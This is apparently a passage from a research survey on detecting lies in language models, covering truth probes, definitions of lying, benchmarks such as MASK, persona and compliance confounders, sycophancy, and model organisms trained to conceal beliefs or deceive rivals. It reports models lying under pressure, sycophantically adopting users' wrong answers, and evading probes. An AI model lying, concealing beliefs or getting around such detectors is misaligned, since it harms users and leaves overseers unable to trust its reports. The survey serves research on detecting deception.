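The probe's score, however, rose by 0.38 when the user merely asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, and by 0.64 when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one the user had supplied. Tran concludes that on this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. This fits the attitude reading, on which errors the model accepts should score high. Repetition could also have raised the score by making the answers more familiar, but among the repeated errors the rise in score was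 only weakly related to any rise in likelihood.

This evidence is narrow. On questions the probe had not seen, the rise for repeated errors persisted in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.32, and in Llama-3-8B after Tran removed stray text from its answers, but not in the four other models. Most of the analysis is exploratory, and Tran did not steer the models.

A high score also didn't mean that the model held an error firmly. Firmly held errors should resist correction, but most of the repeated errors disappeared when a later message supplied the right answer. On Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the probe couldn't predict which ones would remain (AUROCs of 0.39, 0.49 and 0.62, all compatible with chance). Corrections almost always came from giving the model an answer to copy. Asking Qwen2.5-7B again corrected none of its errors, supplying the right answer corrected 65, and objecting without offering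 an alternative corrected 12 but made 71 right answers wrong.

### When one number predicts what a model does

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked only at what models write and found much more unity. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: patients who may have kidney disease, social science experiments whose results the model has to forecast, and transcripts of Werewolf, a game where players try to work out which of them is the werewolf. For each case they asked the model 16 separate questions about the same unknown fact. Three asked how likely it was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out or take a bet.

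Their hypothesis is that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-no decision they assume

logit P(act) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. Without this restriction the hypothesis would be nearly empty, since a single number can encode any behaviour at all if the rule for decoding it is flexible enough. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, for example, that point is z = 1/3. The model would then act 80% of the time when z is 0.5 and 20% of the time when z is 0.2.

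Some of the questions have a correct threshold to compare with this. If a bet gains two points when the player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise, its expected gain is 2z − (1 − z), which is positive when z is above 1/3. The same threshold applies if missing a werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. Smolin and Wilder compared three models in detail. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the correct threshold however they phrased the problem. Weaker models often used a higher threshold when the decision was described as a bet.

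To test the hypothesis, they estimated z from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in them. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

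This doesn't contradict Tran's results. Tran's models have 3 to 32 billion parameters and are now several generations old, and Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models are less coherent. Smolin and Wilder also didn't measure activations, and their main tests used separate questions without a user arguing back. One of their experiments suggests that unity has limits. When they let two models reason about a case several times before asking for a probability, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning had come first. A truth score taken before the model reasons could therefore miss the belief that guides its decision.

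### Does coherent behaviour need a truth direction?

Some philosophers hold that a system has a belief if attributing it predicts the system's actions well enough. On that view, no particular internal state is necessary, and Smolin and Wilder's results would be good evidence of belief by themselves. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile, and that interpretability should rest on behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to examine internals because there was little behaviour to go on, but sixteen short questions per case now seem to reveal quite a lot. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a certain kind of activation.

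However, a model's self-reports can differ from its behaviour. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two profiles and compared the attribute each model reported as most important with the pattern in its choices. The choices were predictable, but the models had limited ability to report what drove them.

Coherent answers could easily arise without a truth direction. A program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and compares it with a threshold would answer all 16 questions consistently. It would have a number that works like a degree of belief about one fact, but no general mark for truth. A language model might do something similar for each kind of problem, or keep its estimate in its written reasoning. Most of the decision questions also ask whether to act, so they contain no statement for a truth direction to score.

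A truth direction also does not guarantee coherence. Vicidomini's probe separated well-known facts from falsehoods almost perfectly in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Smolin and Wilder found only a weak and noisy link between belief and action in weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The Werewolf task could combine the two lines of research. Researchers could add the sentence "Player 3 is the werewolf" to the transcript, record its truth score, and check whether the score matches the z they estimate from the model's decisions. They could then shift the score and ask all 16 questions again. If the model relies on the direction, its stated probability, vote and bets should all move together, as they would if z had changed. If only the stated probability moves, the direction holds an assessment that the decisions don't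 depend on. Researchers could also erase the direction. If the answers stayed as coherent as before, their coherence would not depend on it.

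## What must a detector measure to catch a lie?

Researchers who build lie detectors for language models usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. That definition is incomplete, because actors also say things they believe to be false without lying. Fallis (2008), in *What is Lying?*, adds that a liar must believe that the philosopher Paul Grice's norm of conversation, "Do not say what you believe to be false," is in effect. An actor who announces on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark doesn't think the norm applies to him there.

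Fallis's definition of lying does not require an intention to deceive. A shoplifter caught on camera may deny the theft without expecting anyone to believe him, and most people would still call that a lie. In a later paper, *Lying as a Violation of Grice's First Maxim of Quality*, Fallis accepts that his definition wrongly counted some statements as lies and revises it while keeping Grice's norm.

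A lie differs from an error because someone who makes an error believes what she says. A lie can even be true. A driver who believes a bridge is closed and tells a rival it is open has lied, even if the bridge reopened an hour ago. Dictionary definitions often require a lie to be false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes such definitions as too narrow.

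People can also deceive without lying. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who says there is no board meeting on Thursday, hoping the listener will conclude there is none all week. She believes what she says, but she misleads the listener because she also believes there is a meeting on Wednesday.

### Saying, asserting and accepting

To catch a lie, a detector has to establish what the model said, whether the model asserted it, and whether the model accepts it. Let A be 1 if the model asserts a sentence, and 0 if it is only quoting, supposing or acting. Let b be +1 if the model accepts the sentence, −1 if it rejects it, and 0 if it has no view. The model lies when

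A = 1 and b = −1

The condition doesn't include whether the sentence is true. The sentence itself comes from the transcript. A truth score gives at most b, and only if the direction marks acceptance, so the detector must get A from another source.

Even a detector that measures acceptance perfectly could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences that it rejects, 990 in stories and 10 as lies to a user. The detector would flag all 1,000, but only 1% of them would be lies.

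Definitions of lying also disagree about the case b = 0. Under the encyclopedia's most widely accepted definition, a statement is a lie if the speaker "does not believe it" but wants others to, so a model that presents a guess as a fact may be lying. Fallis requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. A detector with a high threshold would flag the guess and one with a low threshold would not, so the choice of threshold partly determines what counts as a lie.

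A has no straightforward value for prefilled responses, which an experimenter writes into the model's turn. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* defines lie detection as classifying whether a statement is a lie "for the model in question" and allows for methods that work on text the model did not generate. A low score on such text could show that the model rejects the statement, but the model has not lied, because it did not make the statement.

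### Seven cases

Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever the truth score of the model's statement is low. The table shows what the detector would do if the direction marks acceptance, if it represents the statement as true, and if it tracks familiarity. The table uses Fallis's definition of a lie.

| Statement | Lie? | Acceptance | Ascribed truth | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere truth: "Paris is in France" | no | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
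| Honest mistake: "Sydney is the capital of Australia", from a model that believes it | no | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm if the mistake is common |
| Lie: "The Louvre is in Madrid", from a model that knows better | yes | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Truth believed false: "Canberra is the capital of Australia", from a model that believes it is Sydney and wants to mislead | yes | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
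| Surprising truth told sincerely: "Reno is west of Los Angeles" | no | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Familiar myth repeated knowingly: "People use only a tenth of their brains" | yes | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Falsehood in role: "Light waves travel through the aether", from a model playing Darwin | no | alarm if the assistant's acceptance counts, none if Darwin's does | alarm if the facts are the standard, none if Darwin's world is | no alarm if the role makes the line likely |

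A familiarity detector does worst, raising a false alarm about Reno and missing the lies about Canberra and the brain. It would also flag honest mistakes about obscure people, which might help to catch errors but would mislabel guesses as lies. It would tend to flag accurate reports of unexpected findings and pass popular falsehoods.

The acceptance and ascribed-truth columns match in the first six rows, so a high score on ordinary lies cannot show which of the two a detector measures. The two can differ when a model goes along with a claim it classes as false. In Tran's conversations, a model could adopt a user's wrong answer and still rate it as very probably false. A detector of ascribed truth would flag that answer, but a detector of acceptance would not if the model now relied on it. Whether the model lied depends on whether acceptance or ascribed truth counts as its belief.

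A detector could also fail in the opposite way if the direction tracks what counts as true by a standard given in the text. Suppose a model must mark homework with an answer key it knows is faulty, and it tells a student that a wrong answer is right. The statement is correct according to the key, so the detector might miss the lie.

The problem in the role-play row is the missing value of A. A detector could correctly register that the assistant rejects the aether and still be wrong to report a lie. Making the detector follow the persona would remove this false alarm, but the detector might then miss falsehoods from a model that slips into a persona while advising a real user. Neither the acceptance detector nor the ascribed-truth detector would flag the board-meeting remark, which is the right result for a lie detector even though the remark deceives the listener.

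### What reading the proposition would add

If "The bridge is safe" gets a low score, an engineer knows at most that the model rejects it. The model might believe that a cable has snapped, that the deck is icy or that the bridge no longer exists, and each calls for a different response. A detector that could read the proposition the model believes would distinguish these cases.

It could also reveal some deception by true statements. In the board-meeting case, it would help to find that the speaker believes there is a meeting on Wednesday. When a model hides a fact by leaving it out, it would likewise help to find that the model believes that fact, since there is no false statement to score.

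An investigator can partly make up for this by writing candidate sentences, such as "There is a meeting on Wednesday", and scoring each one, but only for possibilities she has thought of. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes don't need a complete list of candidate sentences, but a full detector would also have to show that the model accepts that there is a meeting on Wednesday.

Even then, there may be a limit to how specific the report could be. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe someone who says he left his keycard at home. He may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, so there may be no fact about which of these more detailed propositions he believes.

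### How researchers establish what a model believes

To test a lie detector, researchers need to know what the model believes without relying on the detector. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) find this out by asking the model when it has no reason to lie. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a value to fill in, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". A pressure prompt gives the model a motive to state a false value. The researchers separately ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions.

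Another language model extracts the value from each reply. This gives a statement S, made under pressure, and a belief B, which the researchers compare with the true value T. If the neutral answers conflict, or the tested model can't answer, they record "no belief" and don't count the statement as a lie.

| Statement S | Belief B | Truth T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4% | 11.4% | lie, accurate belief |
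| 9% | 9% | 11.4% | honest, inaccurate belief |
| 11.4% | 9% | 11.4% | lie, although the statement is true |

Only the value of T comes from the benchmark's own example; the other values are invented. The table shows why honesty and accuracy need to be measured separately. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples and held accurate beliefs in 72.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and held accurate beliefs in 82.2%. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1%, but held accurate beliefs in 23.0%. A small model like this often has no consistent belief to contradict, so its low rate of lying is weaker evidence of honesty.

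Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. If the manual labels were all correct, a perfect detector would score only about 86% accuracy against the automatic ones.

The method assumes that pressure does not change the belief a model states in a neutral setting. Ren and colleagues try to make this assumption hold by avoiding prompts that present new evidence, since those might change the belief. They build an intention to mislead into the scenarios and do not check for it separately.

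von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use a similar idea, which they call default belief. This is the answer that a model's ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and discard questions on which the assistant disagrees with the facts. A lie is then any statement that contradicts the default belief, even if it fits a role the model is playing.

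Von Klinski and colleagues cite Fallis's definition of lying but use only the part about believing a statement false. They therefore count a flat-earther character's claim as a lie, although the norm in his definition would exclude it. They accept that such statements are not clear examples of deception, but include them because a user reads the same false content whatever the model's reason for writing it.

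Discarding the questions that the assistant gets wrong leaves only those where the model's default belief matches the truth. The data therefore contain no honest mistakes and no true statements that the model believes are false. MASK keeps questions that models get wrong, so it could supply both.

### Why these labels are hard to trust

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They expect similar problems with lies, because lying also depends on belief.

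A model can make a false statement without believing it is false. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may know that the answers are wrong (b = −1). It may instead produce them by reflex, without any view of their truth (b = 0), or it may have learned that Alice's name changes which answer is right (b = +1). The model would write the same thing in all three cases.

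Role-play creates another problem. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. The system prompt supplies the facts, so MASK includes no neutral questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was talking to the President. When they asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real applications. They concede that the question may have made the model suspicious.

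A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this. Models playing MASK characters, by contrast, almost always gave their real identity once told that they could stop role-playing. If Gemini really believed that it was Qwen, its claim was an honest mistake, even though the claim would count as a lie when judged against Gemini's usual answer.

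This difficulty is milder for observers of animals, who can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions. Observers of a language model know neither its goals nor its beliefs, and in a plain conversation the model takes no actions that could contradict its words.

Some evidence supports the labels. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie, and its answers about whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This suggests the model can usually identify its earlier false statements. But a novelist would also admit that a character's statement was false, so the result is better evidence about b than about A.

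Other researchers have also found lies difficult to label. Researchers at Anthropic compared neutral answers with answers under pressure, then had GPT-5 review the apparent lies to remove borderline cases, which changed about 25% of the labels. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* notes that most of the lies in a contest between lie detectors were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals.

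*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the most developed reply. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw) and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 model organisms of their own from models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some, for example, believe the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

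The models had learned to write that reasoning, so it might not reflect what drove their answers. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested whether the belief affected new tasks. Translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French requires a choice between masculine and feminine forms, and a model that believes the user is a woman should write "contente". The models based on Qwen 3.5 27B used the trained gender in 60% of such tasks on average, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. An earlier model trained to believe the user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

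The translation test tests acceptance more closely than MASK's neutral questions do, because the model has to use the belief to make a choice about something other than whether the belief is true. The test is imperfect because a model can often translate a sentence without deciding the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in any test of a lie detector. Before labelling a statement a lie, someone must detect the model's contrary belief, so the test set contains only lies that at least one method can detect. Labels based on written reasoning favour detectors that read that reasoning. Labels based on neutral answers exclude any belief that a model conceals in every setting, which is the kind an auditor would most want to find.

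They also distinguish two uses of a detector. An auditor looking for harmful behaviour could benefit from any signal that correlates with lying, and may not need to establish what the model believes. But someone who wants to claim with 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal needs a detector that tracks belief, as well as labels good enough to show that it does.

Smith and colleagues do not think the difficulties are insurmountable. They suggest ruling out role-play more carefully, studying how beliefs persist across contexts, and working with models that act as well as talk. A researcher commenting on *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* on the forum LessWrong agreed that the problems had slowed progress but remained optimistic.

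### When an answer and a probe disagree

A model's answer can conflict with a truth probe for reasons other than lying, as *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) shows, so such a conflict can't replace separate belief labels. The paper compares the probability that a model's output gives to the correct answer with the probability from a linear probe, and divides each range into thirds.

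| | Model below 1/3 | Model between | Model above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe above 2/3** | "deception" | heterogeneity | agreement |
| **Probe between** | model confabulation | agreement | heterogeneity |
| **Probe below 1/3** | agreement | probe confabulation | probe error |

The paper's example asks whether Sting, the singer of the band The Police, is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, so "yes" gets 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, if we ignore other words. The probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. The model and the probe are both confident but disagree, so the case falls in the "deception" cell.

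In confabulation, the model's output is confidently wrong while the probe's prediction is uncertain. If the probe assigns the right answer a probability of 0.55 and the model assigns it 0.1, the probe counts as correct, even though its prediction indicates only uncertainty. In heterogeneity, the probe and the model's output do well on different questions, as we would expect if they used different information.

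Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK, a collection of true and false factual claims, produced many cases of "deception", and it also produced many probe errors. On CREAK, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and think a better one could change the results, especially on CREAK. Many of the apparent deceptions may therefore have come from a badly worded prompt.

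They put "deception" in quotation marks because a confident contradiction is not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. Their results on science questions also call for caution. GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so the answers contained information that the probe missed. That would be surprising if the probe measured what the model believed and the answers merely distorted it.

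## What do existing activation-based lie detectors respond to?

A probe picks up whatever best separates its two groups of training examples. Developers of lie detectors label the groups honest and deceptive, but the examples usually differ in other ways too, and a detector may respond to those differences instead. Most existing detectors are trained on one of the contrasts in this table.

| Contrast | Example | What else differs |
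|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" or "in South Africa" | True statements are often likelier, more widely believed and what a user asked for |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | "The blue whale is the", after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | The instruction, and nothing in the sentence |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | "Yes" or "No" after an honest or a deceptive answer | Whether the prompt told the model to lie |

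The best-known detector of the second kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who adapted a method by Zou and colleagues. They put the same factual sentence in the model's turn twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They left the last five tokens of the sentence out of the training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that a sentence cut off at "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so the probe can't rely on its truth. But this also means the probe is never trained on a finished lie.

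Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that these probes capture an intention to deceive, but a probe that merely recognised the instruction would give the same result. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a control in which probes could still separate the two instructions even though the inserted replies made no claim and so could not be lies.

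How well the instruction stands in for lying depends on how often the model obeys. If it lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, and the two are equally common, the training label matches what the model did in a share of cases equal to

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

With rates of 5% and 80%, that is 87.5%.

On MASK questions where the model knew the facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.374 with the original instructions and 0.697 with instructions about dishonesty under pressure. However, Natarajan and colleagues chose the second set after seeing how each set did on the same data. They also cite earlier findings that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, where the model says false things without asserting them.

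Cooney and colleagues train the third kind of detector, the did-you-lie probe, on questions about which country a city is in. They instruct the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then ask whether it lied and record the activation over its "Yes" or "No". Because the model is sometimes told to deny its lie, "No" doesn't always follow an honest answer. But every deceptive example includes an instruction to lie, so a probe could learn to detect that instruction.

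### True and false answers under one persona

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier detectors on models playing people who reject basic facts. The 15 personas include five real-world types, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five from history, such as a phrenologist. The system prompts describe the character but give no instructions on how to answer. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said it was real, while the conspiracy theorist persona said the government had faked it.

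This form of the test is too easy. Every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a detector could classify them all correctly by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the persona prompt. The true answer is then prefilled, and the model would be unlikely to write it in character.

They built three further tests, each of which sets truth against something that usually accompanies it.

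- In the likelihood test, the model sees 16 rounds of number questions under a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, and most of the answers shown are wrong. By the next question, the wrong answer has an average log probability of −0.001, which is close to certainty, and the right one −4.383.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
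- In the compliance test, the prompt demands an integer in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives each detector's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking answers that match the assistant's default belief above answers that contradict it.

| What the training labels contrast | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
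|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
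| Characters with a motive to be honest or to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

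Only one earlier probe beats chance on compliance, and its developers chose the opposite of its obvious sign because that worked better in their tests. With the obvious sign, it would score 0.044, like the others.

The new probe is trained on the true and false statements from the second row, plus questions about chemical symbols under a prompt to give the wrong answer. For example, if the prompt is to always answer "No" and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, "Yes" still counts as honest. This directly trains the probe to distinguish truth from compliance and likelihood, so the perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues note. The 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no personas.

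### What the reversals imply for the four readings

The compliance test is evidence against the view that these detectors measure what the model accepts. Llama surely accepts that 7 + 6 is 13, and the type of bracket doesn't affect that, yet the detectors ranked "(13)" below "[11]". They seem to respond to whether a reply is the right one to give, which normally includes being true. This is close to the truth-property reading, but the property is broader than truth.

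The reversal doesn't mean that truth has no effect on the score. Let τ be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let κ be +1 for a reply that follows the instructions and −1 for one that doesn't. If the score is roughly

aτ + cκ

then in the compliance test κ is always −τ, and the score becomes (a − c)τ. It reverses whenever c is larger than a. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses scores on negated sentences in the same way.

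The likelihood test gives mixed evidence on the familiarity reading. Probes trained on true and false statements passed it, as did the did-you-lie probe, so the likelihood of an answer in its context doesn't determine the sign of their scores. The Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe scored 0.399, slightly worse than chance. But each round also gives a "factual assessment" of the question before the model answers, so a detector could pass by checking the answer against that text. The fact that 11 is prime also remains familiar from training, whatever answer sixteen rounds of a game make likely, so the test can't rule out that the detectors respond to common belief.

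The persona results offer evidence about whose acceptance a detector might measure. Several probes scored 1.000 on Nora's arithmetic, so they weren't following her opinion, though the prompt only describes that opinion and leaves the model free to contradict it. When the model fully plays a character, the did-you-lie probe's score falls from 0.901 to 0.328, possibly because the model answers the follow-up question in character. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round has lied, because he believes it is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues attribute failures of this kind at least partly to confounders such as compliance. But something else must be involved on Gemma 4, where the did-you-lie probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

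Their own probe shows that when Llama plays someone who disagrees with the ordinary assistant, its activations still reflect how an answer compares with the assistant's view. The probe could be detecting whether the assistant accepts the answer or, equally well, whether the answer is factually correct, since the dataset contains only questions that the assistant gets right. The same direction sorts answers about the Moon landing, cholera and burning fuel, so it can't also encode which of these subjects an answer is about, as the proposition reading would require.

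Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They induced every persona with a system prompt, whereas models in real use tend to drift into personas over long conversations. The researchers expect that further confounders exist and that some could make their probe fail. The probe did worst on fictional characters. It scored 0.892 under the shared prompt for a Harry Potter wizard, who might be asked whether a winged horse is a living animal.

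### Lies that please the user

In the persona data, a false answer suits the role the model is playing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests two other cases where a falsehood suits the situation. In the sycophancy data, Llama 3.3 70B first answers a science or mathematics question with no further context. A user who claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, then asks the same question and states a preferred answer. The reply counts as a lie if the model switches to the user's answer. The comparison cases are replies where the model keeps its original answer.

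Probes trained on the paper's five ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of around 0.55 on this data. They may have missed the lies, but the model may also have accepted what the apparent expert said. In that case, a probe that measured acceptance should score the switched answers as high as the original ones, giving an AUROC near 0.5.

The second dataset, expectation-inverted, prompts the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then has it produce true and false statements. Because the user expects falsehoods, the dataset labels the true statements as lies. Probes trained on ordinary truth again scored around 0.55. With these labels, a probe that detects factual truth should score near 0 and one that detects what the user expects should score near 1, so the probes seem to mix the two. The probe trained on this dataset was the one that scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths.

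A probe trained on all the data at once did well on every dataset. The paper concludes that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it. But the labels in the expectation-inverted data reverse factual truth, so a direction that fits all the labels can't be tracking factual truth alone. It would have to track something closer to whether a statement meets the expectations of the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues labeled a similar situation the opposite way, counting the true answer as honest even when the prompt demands a false one, and also found a direction that fits. The activations seem to contain enough information to fit either labeling, and the researcher's labels determine which direction the probe finds.

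Training a model into a chat assistant makes sycophantic lies harder to catch with ordinary truth probes. Transfer to the sycophancy data fell from 0.74 before this training to 0.62 after it for Llama 70B, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but it didn't test whether the change in the activations causes the behaviour.

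### Two labels that coincide when the model is honest

When a model answers honestly, the right answer and the model's own answer are the same. A probe fitted to such examples could learn to detect either one. The two differ only when the model is dishonest, which is when a lie detector has to work.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) described and tested this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. They trained probes on Alice's examples and applied them to Bob's. A probe that tracks the right answer should still classify 68 as true, while a probe that tracks the model's output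 should classify 78 as true instead.

Probes on middle layers usually stayed with the right answer, and those on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues measure success as

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor comes from a probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels and the ceiling from one fitted to the correct labels in Alice's examples. The best method recovered 89% of this gap, or 75% when they trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. For hard questions the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. The models clearly retained a good deal of information about the right answer while giving the wrong one.

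*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines the problem in a simpler game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always identical. A probe fitted only to allies therefore gets exactly the same training whether its developer calls it a truth probe or a required-answer probe. With rivals the two labels are opposites, so for any such probe

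AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with rewards until it deceived rivals every time, the probe fitted to allies scored an average of 0.006 for the truth at the last layer, but a probe fitted to allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations. A score far below chance is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it. The paper doesn't claim that this explains other low scores, such as the 0.374 on MASK.

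Probes trained on honest data can show this reversal, but they don't always. On two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, the ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Refitting a probe can also give misleading results. Across 14 versions of the system prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, probes refitted to each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000 with rivals, while a single probe fitted only once scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect with allies.

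The direction that detected lies more accurately had less influence on the model's answers. The paper reports steering a Gemma model that was instructed to deceive, on trials where it answered rivals and the secret was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged only from 0.37 to 0.52 when steering along the direction fitted to allies and rivals, compared with 0.16 to 0.93 along the direction fitted to allies alone. If accepting the secret value means relying on it when answering, the more accurate direction looks less like acceptance here. However, adding the same vector on every trial might simply have biased the model towards one answer.

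The experiments are narrow. The prompt usually states the secret, so the probe could be detecting a copy of that text. In a variant where the model had to infer the secret by comparing the lengths of two queues, a probe could still recover it, but only in deeper layers. Fitting a probe to rivals as well as allies also requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model nobody has caught lying.

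### Better detection in more capable models

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. One detector is a language model that reads each transcript, including any written reasoning, and judges whether the reply is a lie. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, and the researchers kept only the questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For all four detectors, accuracy rose with the models' general capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This trend is encouraging and may partly reflect clearer representations of honesty in stronger models. But every lie followed a prompt that encouraged lying, so stronger models may also just have clearer representations of the request to lie.

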